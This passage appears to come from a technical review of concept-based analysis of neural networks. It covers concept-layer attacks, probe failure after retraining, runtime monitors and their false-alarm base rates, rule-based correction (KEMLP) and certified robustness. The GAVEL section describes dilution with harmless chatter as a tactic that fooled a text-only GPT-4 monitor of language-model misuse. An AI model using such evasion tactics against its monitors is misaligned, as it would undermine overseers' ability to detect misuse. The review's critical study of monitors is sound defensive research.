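The larger values can't be minimum distances in this layer. The model has 312 readings between 0 and 1, so any two sets of readings are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model puts two birds in different classes, replacing one bird's readings with the other's changes the class, so the shortest successful change can't be longer than the distance between them. Even 14.30 is implausible, because it amounts to completely flipping about 204 of the 312 readings.

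Sridhar calls the sizes "relative" without saying what they are relative to, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The published algorithm may explain more of it, because it searches for a change that gives every losing class the same score, just below the target's. This can require a much larger change than necessary.

The link between the readings and pixel changes is also weak. Sridhar proves that if a pixel change of size 1 can move the readings by at most L, then moving them by d takes a pixel change of at least d / L. But L can be very large for a deep network, and Sridhar doesn't measure it. If L were 1,000, even a distance of 14.30 would guarantee only that an attacker must change the image by at least 0.0143 in total.

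Sridhar also claims that a larger change in the readings always takes a larger change in the pixels. This doesn't follow, because some concepts are easier to change than others. If a pixel change of 10 raises one reading by 0.5, while a change of 0.1 raises another by 0.8, the second attack is easier even though it changes the readings more.

The evidence from actual images is two albatross pictures, on which the undefended model changed its classification and the defended one didn't. All the experiments use only 15 of the 200 bird species. An attacker who could write directly to the concept layer of a running system could probably overwrite the class too, so the pixel attacks by Sinha and colleagues are better evidence of the practical risk. SPECTRA protects the step from concepts to class, which attached probes don't have, so it wouldn't make their readings any more reliable.

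### What happens to the probes after retraining

Retraining changes the activations that a probe reads, but the probe keeps the weights it learned from the old network. Dankworth and Schwalbe warned in 2025 that retraining could therefore accidentally destroy the concept readings. The later experiments kept the probes fixed, so they show how often this happens. The table gives F1 on unaltered concept images before and after retraining on each kind of attack.

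| Network | Symbols: before | After PGD | After ConPAtt | Strokes: before | After PGD | After ConPAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.456 | 0.146 | 0.181 | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.763 |
| M3 | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.911 | 0.879 | 0.895 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.448 | 0.329 | 0.305 | 0.885 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| VGG-16 | 0.653 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.850 | 0.847 |
| ViT | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.204 | 0.746 | 0.796 | 0.785 |

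ConPAtt retraining severely damages some of VGG-16's concept readings. The probe for "STOP" falls from 0.904 to 0.018, "octagonal" from 1.000 to 0.635, and "circle" from 1.000 to 0.463, although "diamond" stays at 0.997. Retraining on PGD examples does about the same damage, so the attack on the rules isn't the cause.

The retrained VGG-16 must still distinguish the symbols, because it classifies nearly all traffic signs correctly and a 30 km/h sign differs from a 50 km/h sign only in its number. The information has probably moved to a different direction in the activations, or to a different layer, where the old probe doesn't detect it.

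Retraining can also improve a fixed probe's readings. On ResNet-8, the F1 for "crossing" rises from 0.816 to 0.970, and the other five strokes improve too. Since the probes are fixed, the retrained network must separate the strokes more clearly along the same directions. PGD, ConPAtt and reversed ConPAtt all produce nearly the same gain, so it may come from training on altered images or just from more training. But compliance on clean digits falls slightly, from 0.987 to 0.975. Better readings don't guarantee higher compliance, particularly when some rules contradict each other.

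The probes' accuracy after retraining doesn't affect the retrained network's classifications, so Dankworth and colleagues report it "for transparency only". But a runtime monitor would use the probes' readings on every image.

#### Dead probes and high compliance

VGG-16's compliance on clean traffic signs is 0.956 after ConPAtt retraining, up from 0.910 when its probes worked. Dankworth and colleagues warn that rules can hold because the probes detect nothing. They don't examine whether this explains VGG-16's score, but their tables suggest that it does.

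With silent probes, only the rule for the predicted class can fail. Of the 12,630 images in the standard GTSRB test set, 4,410 show signs from the eight classes with rules. A perfect classifier would therefore break one rule on 34.9% of the images and none on the rest. Its compliance would be 1 − 0.349 / 8, or 0.956, which matches the reported score to three decimal places.

The symbol probes failed just as badly on the PGD-retrained VGG-16, and its compliance score barely changes under attack. The score is 0.955 on clean signs, 0.956 on images made to break the rules and 0.957 on images made to satisfy them. Probes that detect no symbols would produce this result as long as the class predictions stayed mostly correct, whereas working probes should react to at least one of the two attacks.

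The match suggests that the probes do worse on photographs than on artificial signs. On artificial signs, the ConPAtt-retrained network's probes still score 0.997 for "inverted triangle" and 0.843 for "white with a red border". If they worked equally well on photographs, the give-way rule would usually hold and compliance should be closer to 0.963. Errors on other rules could cancel this gain, so the calculation isn't conclusive. Testing the probes on labelled photographs would settle the question.

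### Repairing the probes

Dankworth and Schwalbe suggested three ways to protect the readings during retraining: freezing the early layers, retraining the network and the probes in turn, or training both together. They didn't test any of them, and neither did the 2026 preprint.

**Freezing the early layers** means leaving every layer up to the last probe unchanged and retraining only the later ones. Each probe then receives the same activations for a given image as before, so its accuracy can't change. Any altered image that produced a false reading before retraining will still produce it afterwards, even if the later layers learn to classify the image correctly. If a probe sits near the output, freezing also leaves little of the network to retrain.

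**Alternating** means retraining the network for a while, refitting the probes to its new activations, and repeating. The simplest version is to refit the probes once at the end. For traffic signs, this would need no new labelling, since there are already 7,227 labelled images. It would show whether VGG-16 lost its symbol information at those layers or just moved it. If the new probes scored well, the old ones were out of date; otherwise, the information would have to be in other layers or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Refitting also changes which images break a rule, so a developer would need to search for violations again with the new probes.

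**Joint training** adds the probes' errors to the loss, so the network has to keep the concepts readable as it learns. This requires concept labels during retraining. A developer could derive them from the class labels, since every stop sign is red and octagonal, but that would bring back the correlation that the artificial signs were designed to remove. Adding artificial signs to each batch would avoid this, but the classification loss would have to skip any sign with no correct class, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

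The closest tested method is the adversarial concept training by Sinha and colleagues, which trains concepts and classes together on attacked images with concept labels. In bottleneck models, it made concepts harder to erase but clearly reduced accuracy on birds. For attached probes, Dankworth and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered concept images, so it is unknown how many readings would survive an attack before retraining, let alone after it.

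## How does a runtime monitor check concepts, and what does it catch?

A runtime monitor checks whether the concept readings for each input fit the network's predicted class, and it raises an alarm when they don't. In published tests, concept monitors detect many images altered by known attacks, but those attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the monitor. The monitors miss most of the network's mistakes on unaltered images unless they also flag many correct predictions.

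### From a photograph to an alarm

Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign and the network classifies it as "no entry". A monitor based on concept rules works as follows:

1. While the network processes the photograph, the monitor copies the activations of the layers that have probes.
2. The probes turn these activations into readings, such as 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal".
3. A formula combines the readings with the network's confidence in "stop sign", say 0.3. Under the minimum t-norm, the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" then has a truth value of 0.3.
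4. The monitor compares this value with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the rule counts as broken.
5. If the rule holds, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise it flags the prediction or hands the decision over, for example to a slower network, another sensor or the driver.

Some monitors replace the rule in step 3 with a score, such as how closely the readings resemble those of earlier inputs or how uncertain the readings are. No monitor has the true label, so a rule-based monitor still accepts a wrong answer when the readings are wrong in the same way.

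A fixed threshold is only meaningful if the readings are calibrated, so that a concept read at 0.9 is present 90% of the time. Schwalbe and colleagues tested probes that detect body parts and measured the maximum gap between readings and actual frequencies. This gap averaged 0.15 for probes trained with an ordinary loss, but 0.88 for probes trained with a loss that gives rare concepts extra weight. Calibrating the second kind after training only reduced the gap to 0.77. Dankworth and colleagues gave rare traffic-sign symbols extra weight in a similar way, so a threshold on those readings would need particular care.

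### How often is an alarm right?

At a given threshold, a monitor's detection rate is the share of errors that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random error gets a higher alarm score than a random correct prediction. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

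The share of alarms that flag real errors also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a network processes 10,000 images and gets 100 wrong. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the errors, but also 495 of the 9,900 correct predictions. Of the 585 alarms, 90 flag real errors, or about 15%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

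If an attacker altered half the images and every alteration caused an error, about 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. Tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked images can therefore make a monitor look far more useful than it would be in ordinary use.

The eight traffic-sign rules from Dankworth and colleagues would make a poor alarm on their own. Their M3 network misclassifies about 1.5% of clean signs, but 6.2% of its rule checks fail. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any rule fails would flag at least 6.2% of images, and it would flag that few only if all eight rules always failed together. Even then, at most about a quarter of the alarms could be right. If each flagged image broke only one rule, the monitor would flag about half of all images. Dropping the contradictory and poorly read rules would help, but only the rule for "give way" would remain.

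### Rules about body parts

In 2022, Schwalbe and colleagues tested fuzzy rules as a monitor for two networks that find people in photographs, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Their rule required every eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle to belong to a person. If the probes detect an arm at a pixel where the network reports no person, the rule has a low truth value there. The monitor averages the violations over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, so that one stray pixel doesn't trigger an alarm, and uses the highest average as the image's score. The errors were all natural, and an image counted as faulty if people the network missed filled at least half of any window.

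The AUC was 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and at most 0.70 for EfficientDet. Keeping degrees of truth, instead of rounding every reading to 0 or 1, raised the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02. The benefit was larger at the default threshold of 0.5, where the F1 for Mask R-CNN was 0.15 with rounding and 0.28 with Łukasiewicz logic. Tuning the threshold raised both F1 scores to about 0.46, but tuning requires labelled images.

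Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of errors. At one threshold, the monitor detected at least 98% of EfficientDet's faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. But the scores suggest that about 58% of the images were faulty, and if so, flagging every image would do almost as well. On a measure that heavily favours detection, all six versions of the EfficientDet monitor score 0.993, the same as flagging every image would at that share. For Mask R-CNN, where the published share of faulty images is 27.7%, flagging every image would score 0.975, exactly what the monitor scored.

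With a stricter threshold, at least 95% of the monitor's alarms for EfficientDet were correct, but it found only about a tenth of the faulty images. This setting is more useful for collecting errors to study than for protecting pedestrians. The images with the worst rule scores revealed patterns, such as EfficientDet missing people whose faces were slightly covered. Some rule violations were artefacts at the edges of people, where the coarse body-part readings extended past their outlines.

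A second rule, that every detected person must have a body part, illustrates the base-rate problem. It was meant to catch false detections of people, which made up 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's detections and 0.03% of EfficientDet's. With calibrated readings and the product t-norm, the AUC for EfficientDet was a near-perfect 0.985, but the best F1 was only 0.08 because correct detections outnumbered false ones by more than 3,000 to one.

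### Comparing concept heatmaps

Probes need images with concept labels. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this labelling by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when the text describes the image. The researchers trained a linear map from the activations of their classifier, a ResNet18 for ten kinds of animals and vehicles, to CLIP's numbers for the same images. They could then compare the classifier's activations with phrases for concepts such as "metallic" or "ears".

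For each image, the monitor compares 18 concepts in pairs and records, for example, whether "metallic" scores higher than "ears". The result is a grid of 324 zeros and ones, which the researchers call a heatmap. They built two reference heatmaps for each class, one from clean, correctly classified images and one from attacked images that the network had wrongly put in that class. The monitor flags a new image if its heatmap overlaps more with the one from attacked images. The heatmap preserves the ranking of the concepts but discards how far apart their scores are.

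The table gives the totals for the test images. FAB is an iterative attack that looks for the smallest successful change. All attacks used a limit of 8/255. This limit applies to each pixel, except in the fourth row, where it applies to the combined change across the whole image.

| Source of the errors | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 5.0% |
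| FGSM | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| PGD, whole-image limit | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Random mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| Natural errors | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The fourth row matters little, because that attack was so weak that the network still classified 96.3% of the altered images correctly. For the other attacks, the researchers tested the monitor on the same kinds of attack they had used to build its reference heatmaps. If one image in 100 came from a PGD attack, only about 3% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

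The result for natural errors is hard to interpret. The reported total detection rate is 16.3%, but the rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, so the total can't be their average. Averaging the classes gives a detection rate of about 74% and a false-alarm rate of about 28%. The test included only about 41 natural errors, or about four per class. The network misclassifies 3.3% of images, and at that rate, about one alarm in ten would flag a real error, whether one uses the reported total or the class averages.

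CLIP itself might make a better monitor, though Hu and colleagues consider it too computationally heavy to run on every image. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 test images that ResNet18 got wrong, so an alarm whenever the two models disagreed would catch at least those 145 errors, or about 89%. CLIP misclassified about 60 of the 5,000 test images, including 18 that ResNet18 also got wrong, so there would be about 42 false alarms, a rate below 1%. A developer with enough compute to run both models would need a good reason to prefer the heatmaps.

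Hu and colleagues also applied CLIP's own classification method to the mapped activations and found that, under PGD attacks, the activations no longer indicated the right class in 93% of cases. When images were misclassified as trucks, the activations even matched most of the concepts expected of a truck, so a rule such as "truck implies wheels" would often hold and miss the error. This result supports Dankworth and Schwalbe's prediction that ordinary attacks would tend to change concepts and class together.

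In 84 of 145 natural errors (58%), the activations still indicated the right class, so the concept readings disagreed with the predicted class and a rule might catch the mistake. Concept rules may therefore be more useful against natural errors than against PGD. But the method for locating errors isn't fully reliable. When the researchers damaged one block of the network's earlier layers, the method attributed most of the resulting errors to the final layer.

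### Ranking concepts

A monitor can also check how many of the strongest concepts belong to the predicted class. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses CLIP both as the classifier and to score the concepts. Each class has a list of concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. With ten concepts per class, the method takes the ten highest-scoring concepts across all classes and predicts the class with the most concepts among them. If seven of the ten belong to "camel", the confidence is 0.7. A second version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight. The monitor flags predictions with low confidence.

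In one example, CLIP's usual method confidently classifies a photograph of a ship near a road as a car. The top concepts come from both "car" and "truck", which lowers the confidence and lets a person see what misled the model.

The abstract reports reductions in the false-positive rate of 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet and 9 on EuroSAT. EuroSAT and RESISC45 are both sets of satellite images. A false positive here is a wrong prediction that the monitor accepts, not a false alarm. The table gives the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold lets through 95% of correct ones, so the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%. All the errors were natural, and the figures are for CLIP with a vision transformer.

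| Data | Highest class confidence | Average concept score | Counting top concepts | Weighting by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 58.8% | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 71.3% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| EuroSAT | 80.2% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| RESISC45 | 80.4% | 82.3% | 86.3% | 76.5% |

The best version catches 31% of errors on ImageNet, compared with 27% for the standard method of using the highest class confidence. The main ImageNet figure comes from the counting version and the main EuroSAT figure from the weighting version. Counting makes the monitor worse on RESISC45, and on ImageNet, weighting does slightly worse than averaging the concept scores. Each method also makes its own class predictions, so the errors to detect differ slightly between methods.

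About 78% of the ImageNet alarms would be correct, but only because the classifier mislabels 37% of the images. If it mislabeled 1% of them, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, 6% of the alarms would be correct.

### Measuring uncertainty

Uncertain concept readings could also be a sign of trouble. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to extract a presence score and a location for each concept from a classifier's activations, using labels generated by other models. Their monitor flags an image if the entropy of the presence scores at one chosen layer exceeds a threshold. Entropy is low when scores are near 0 or 1 and highest when they are at 0.5. The monitor doesn't check the scores against any rules, so a confident but wrong reading raises no alarm.

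Ding and colleagues tested detection on ImageNet and on CelebA, where the classifiers sorted celebrity photos by gender. The table compares their monitor with VLAD, the best of six existing detectors in their test.

| Data | Classifier | AUC with concept entropy | AUC with VLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Vision transformer | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 0.948 | 0.876 |
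| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.869 | 0.828 |

These are the highest figures for any of the image monitors against an attack, but the attack was the one-step FGSM, and the paper doesn't give the perturbation limit. The test also measures how well the monitor detects altered images, not classifier errors. In a related experiment, the vision transformer still classified 70% of FGSM-altered CelebA images correctly. An alarm on such an image would count as a success even though the classifier was right.

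For natural errors, Ding and colleagues report average entropies but no detection rates. At the layer their monitor used in the CelebA transformer, the average entropy was 0.222 for correct predictions, 0.246 for natural errors and 0.379 for attacked images. The smaller increase for natural errors suggests that they would be much harder to detect than attacks. Attacks don't always raise entropy, either. At the transformer's first layer on ImageNet, the attack lowered it from 0.225 to 0.171, so a developer needs attacked examples to know which layer to monitor.

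The AUC of 0.869 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet is puzzling because average entropy at the layer used was nearly the same for clean images (0.185) and attacked ones (0.186). A few clean images with very high entropy could account for the similar averages, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

### Monitors without named concepts

A monitor can also use examples to learn which activation patterns accompany errors, without translating the patterns into concepts. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that fits a decision tree to a network's activations. Each path through the tree is a rule about individual neurons, such as "neuron 31 is off and neuron 12 is on". At runtime, the tool tags each prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

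On a small classifier for handwritten digits, a rule with seven conditions on five neurons caught 30% of errors on new images, and 80% of its alarms were correct. The tool did much worse on a large version of CLIP that distinguished cars from trucks. One rule, which used thresholds on three neurons, caught 44% of the errors on the training images with no false alarms. On new images, it caught only 8% of the errors, and only 36% of its alarms were correct.

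The published percentages imply that the new images comprised 100 correct predictions and 49 errors. The error rule therefore raised 11 alarms, four of them correct, which is about what picking images at random would achieve. The rule for correct predictions matched 103 images, and the network was correct on 69 of them (67%), the same share as in the whole test. With 263,168 activations per image and only 48 errors to learn from, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that fit the training images by chance. Gopinath and colleagues present these rules as showing potential, and their main test of the monitor measures speed rather than detection.

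Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, treats activations like a sound signal and measures their frequencies at five points in a ResNet-50. A small network learns to recognise errors from these measurements. Its training data included natural errors, shifted or noisy images, and FGSM and PGD attacks, but the test used only natural errors on CIFAR-10. The average AUC over three training runs was 0.79, with individual scores of 0.50 (chance level), 0.91 and 0.96.

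Other details also call for caution about Arunan's results. Removing one of the main frequency measurements raised the second run's AUC from 0.91 to 0.96. The training and test errors both came from the CIFAR-10 validation set, so they may share images. The standard method, using the highest class confidence, scored only 0.505, no better than guessing, whereas Nguyen and colleagues got 0.86 to 0.89 from it on CIFAR-10 with CLIP. The models differ, but such a weak baseline suggests a problem with the test and makes Arunan's large improvement less convincing.

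### What naming the concepts adds

Alarms are easier to understand when they name concepts. An engineer who reads "There is an arm here but no person" knows where to look, but would not know from "neuron 139445 is at most −1.788", a condition from the CLIP rule in *Prophecy*. A person can also write a concept rule before the network has made any mistakes, whereas a monitor that learns from failures needs a collection of them, and accurate networks produce few.

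It is less clear whether names also improve detection. Translating hundreds of activations into a few concepts discards information, so a classifier that uses all the activations could in principle do at least as well. But when there are few errors to learn from, the smaller set of concepts may prevent the overfitting seen in *Prophecy*. None of these image studies compared a concept monitor with a simple classifier trained to predict errors from the same activations, which would be a fair test.

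The closest comparison involves language models. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to detect 23 named elements in a model's activations as it writes, such as making a threat or discussing taxation. Simple rules then combine these elements. For example, threats together with taxation indicate a scam in which the model poses as a tax authority. They tested GAVEL for nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. For each kind, GPT-4.1 generated misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on similar topics. The table compares GAVEL with a classifier that learned each kind of misuse directly from activations, without named elements.

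| Monitor | Average AUC | False alarms, average | False alarms, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without named elements | 0.97 | 7% | 35% |
| GAVEL | 0.99 | below 1% | below 1% |

The difference in average AUC is small, so a stricter threshold might remove some of the plain classifier's false alarms. For phishing, the classifier's AUC was 0.89 and GAVEL's was 0.99, so the threshold alone doesn't explain GAVEL's advantage there. But the two monitors also learned from different data. Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GAVEL 300 short examples of each element and wrote rules for the same nine scenarios they tested, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of naming.

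GAVEL also remained effective when harmless chatter diluted the harmful content, a tactic meant to fool monitors that read only the text. GPT-4, which judged only the text, detected just 12% of the diluted conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL detected more than 85% in every category. The test didn't include an attack designed to suppress GAVEL's named elements.

GAVEL's false-alarm rate was 8.8% on 500 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, much higher than on the harmless conversations written for the test. It was 0.8% on another 500 from a collection of everyday dialogues. GAVEL's average scores imply that it detects about 92% of misuse. If one conversation in 100 were misuse and the rest resembled UltraChat, about 10% of its alarms would be for actual misuse.

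## Can concept rules correct predictions or give guarantees?

Concept rules can correct many wrong predictions when separate models recognise a sign's class and its attributes. But in the main test of this design, the attacker had direct access only to the class model. Rules can also support mathematical guarantees that hold for every input in a stated range, but so far those ranges are very small.

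### Overruling the classifier

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) used rules to produce a new prediction rather than only raise an alarm. Their system, KEMLP, has a main model that predicts the class of a traffic sign and auxiliary models that detect attributes such as an octagonal border. Unlike concept probes, the auxiliary models are separate networks.

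KEMLP uses two kinds of rules. A permissive rule gives a sufficient condition, such as "octagonal implies stop sign", and adds support for "stop sign" when an auxiliary model detects an octagon. A preventative rule gives a necessary condition, such as "stop sign implies octagonal", and counts against "stop sign" when the auxiliary model detects no octagon.

For a yes-or-no decision about one class, KEMLP adds up a score:

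score = b ± w + (weights of permissive rules whose attribute is present) − (weights of preventative rules whose attribute is missing)

Here w is the main model's weight, which is added if its answer is yes and subtracted if it is no, and b is a constant. The class probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a positive score means yes.

Suppose w is 2, b is 0 and each rule has a weight of 3. An attack makes the main model read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, but the auxiliary model finds no octagon. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives "stop sign" a probability of 27%, so KEMLP rejects that label. If the main model misses a real stop sign but an auxiliary model detects the octagon, the score is −2 + 3 = 1 and the probability is 73%.

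Vacuous truth doesn't distort this score. Without an octagon, "octagonal implies stop sign" holds for both possible answers, so it favours neither.

Gürel and colleagues fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the correct answers most probable. Their main model was right on 99.4% of clean images, so fitting to clean images alone would have given it nearly all the influence. They therefore flipped its output at random on some training examples, which gave the auxiliary models more influence.

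### Results on 12 traffic signs

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 of the 43 classes in GTSRB, with one permissive and one preventative rule per class. Six classes, including "stop" and "yield", each have a border unique within the set, so the border alone identifies them. The other six share borders, so their permissive rules use the sign's content, such as the digits "50" or an arrow.

The system contains 19 models: the main one, 14 for borders and four for content. Before the border models run, a segmentation program removes everything from the photograph except the sign's border. The content models receive only the outlines of the symbol. Both steps discard some of the pixels that an attacker might change.

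The table gives accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps. The perturbation limit is in brightness levels out of 255, and the adversarially trained network learned from attacks with a limit of 8.

| Limit | Ordinary network | With KEMLP | Adversarially trained network | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 92.1% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
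| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |

At a limit of 8, adding KEMLP to the ordinary network helps as much as adversarial training does and reduces clean accuracy less. But the comparison favours KEMLP, because the attacker computed each altered image against the main model. When the adversarially trained network was used alone, this attack targeted the entire system, whereas KEMLP's 18 auxiliary models received images altered to fool a different network.

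Gürel and colleagues couldn't run PGD on the whole KEMLP system because some of its parts, such as the segmentation program, have no usable gradients. They attacked it indirectly by training a substitute network to imitate its answers and computing altered images against the substitute.

KEMLP also helped against attacks that adversarial training doesn't cover. On 40 photographs of stop signs with digitally added stickers, it raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. For natural changes, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4% on images with altered contrast, but only from 76.2% to 78.1% on images with simulated fog.

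These figures are somewhat optimistic because Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values for the share of flipped outputs and reported the best results. They used 0.8 for PGD, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for natural changes, but a car would need one setting for all three. With the share fixed at 0.5, KEMLP still improved robustness across the 46 attacks and corruptions they tested.

### Why independent errors matter

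Gürel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, KEMLP's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of rules grows. In the simplest version, clean and attacked images are equally common, and the main model gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong. KEMLP's average accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(t − f)²)

where n is the number of permissive rules and also the number of preventative rules. The letter t is the chance that an auxiliary model correctly supports or opposes the class when it should, and f is the chance that it does so when it shouldn't.

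With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the theorem guarantees 99.8% accuracy for 12 rules of each kind, but only 39% for one rule of each kind, which is what each class had in the traffic-sign test. The measured gains are therefore much better evidence for KEMLP than the theorem is.

The theorem also assumes that the models err independently once the class is known. Suppose three models each fail on 30% of attacked images. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of those images. If they share the same weakness, that figure may be as high as 30%.

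Shared weaknesses can make a majority vote less reliable than a single sensor. If three sensors each fail on 30% of images and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on 21.6% of images. But if each pair fails together on a different 15% of images, each sensor still fails on 30% of images and the majority is wrong on 45%.

KEMLP's auxiliary models take different inputs, which should make their errors less similar. But 17 of the 18 use the same network design as the main model, and all depend on the segmentation program. If an altered image makes that program cut out the wrong region, every auxiliary model may fail at once.

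Concept probes on one network have more in common, because probes at the same layer read the same activations. An attack that disrupts an early layer can disturb the readings for "red" and "octagonal" as well as the predicted class. Extra probes on that network may therefore add much less protection than the theorem implies.

### From bounded readings to a bounded answer

A certified guarantee for a particular photograph covers every change within a stated limit, including changes that no known attack would find. It can therefore show that small changes to that photograph won't change the answer, which average accuracy can't show. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) derives such guarantees for systems in which several models, called sensors, pass their outputs to a reasoning step.

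They first bound each sensor with randomized smoothing, which replaces a sensor's reading with its average over copies of the image with random noise. A small change to the image changes this average only slightly. If the average is g, the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has size at most C, the new average must lie between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A reading of 0.9 can fall to 0.61 when C equals σ, and to 0.24 when C is twice σ.

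The next step is to find the highest and lowest final probability that these ranges allow. Suppose a sign isn't a stop sign, but an attack could raise the readings for "stop sign" to 0.7 and "octagonal" to 0.3. Without a rule, the attacker might succeed, since 0.7 is above 0.5. Now suppose we add the rule "stop sign implies octagonal", weighted so that any combination that breaks it is 20 times less likely.

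| Combination | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, octagonal | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.210 |
| Stop sign, not octagonal | 0.7 × 0.7 / 20 | 0.0245 |
| Not stop sign, octagonal | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.090 |
| Not stop sign, not octagonal | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.210 |

The two combinations with a stop sign make up 0.2345 of the 0.5345 total, or 44%. Lower readings would only reduce this share, so no change within the limit can make the system output "stop sign".

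This guarantee doesn't require the sensors' errors to be independent, because the calculation assumes both sensors can take their worst values at once. The guarantee may be pessimistic, since a single altered image may not be able to produce both worst values.

The calculation becomes very slow with many variables because each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. With 25 variables, there are about 34 million. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the guarantee exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Their method for large rule networks assumes that a program can add up the combinations for fixed readings. It then searches for a bound on the final answer that is safe but may be loose. For rules that form a simple tree, they can compute the exact bound.

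#### Tests on primates and stock prices

Yang and colleagues trained 25 sensors on photographs of primates, one for each of 18 animals and seven wider groups, such as "ape". The rules state which animals belong to which group and which groups can't overlap. The table shows what share of predictions were provably correct with σ = 0.25 when the attacker altered the input of a random share of the sensors.

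| Sensors attacked | C = 0.25, with rules | C = 0.25, without | C = 0.50, with rules | C = 0.50, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 20% | 76.1% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 72.2% | 52.9% | 53.2% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The advantage at C = 0.25 shrinks from 32 points to eight as the attacker reaches more sensors, which suggests that much of the advantage depends on sensors the attacker leaves alone. If all the sensors use the same photograph, one altered image reaches all of them, and the primate test didn't include that case. The rules also can't separate members of one group, so if an attack completely fools the gorilla sensor, they can't help the system choose between a gorilla and a chimpanzee.

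The permitted changes are tiny compared with those in the retraining experiments by Dankworth and colleagues, who allowed changes of up to 0.3 in the colour values of every pixel. Changing all three colour values of a single pixel by 0.3 gives a total change of about 0.52, which exceeds the larger limit here.

The primate figures are also hard to reconcile. With 10% of sensors attacked at C = 0.25, 95.0% of predictions provably stayed the same but only 85.0% were provably correct, so 10% of predictions must have been provably wrong. The permitted changes include no change, so those predictions must be wrong on unaltered images too. Yet the system's reported clean accuracy is 96.1%, an error rate of only 3.9%. The two measurements may cover different sets of predictions.

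In a second test, Yang and colleagues attacked every sensor. The sensors extracted share prices and price changes from news articles, and the rules required yesterday's price, today's price and the reported change to agree. When each sensor's confidence in its top answer was reduced by 0.5, 100% of price predictions were provably correct with the rules and 94.7% without them. But the researchers changed the confidences directly, not the text, so this guarantee covers only the reasoning step. The results also have a similar inconsistency, because the 94.7% is higher than the sensors' clean accuracy without rules, which was 91.3%.

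### Later work on guarantees

Later methods mostly try to make the reasoning step fast enough for larger systems. *CARE* (2022) combines learned models with rules about attributes, such as "panda implies furry", and about categories. It uses variational inference, which replaces an exact probability calculation with a simpler approximation. *CARE* also reports that adding models without rules or reasoning doesn't achieve similar certified robustness. This addresses the objection that KEMLP's 19 models might beat one even without rules.

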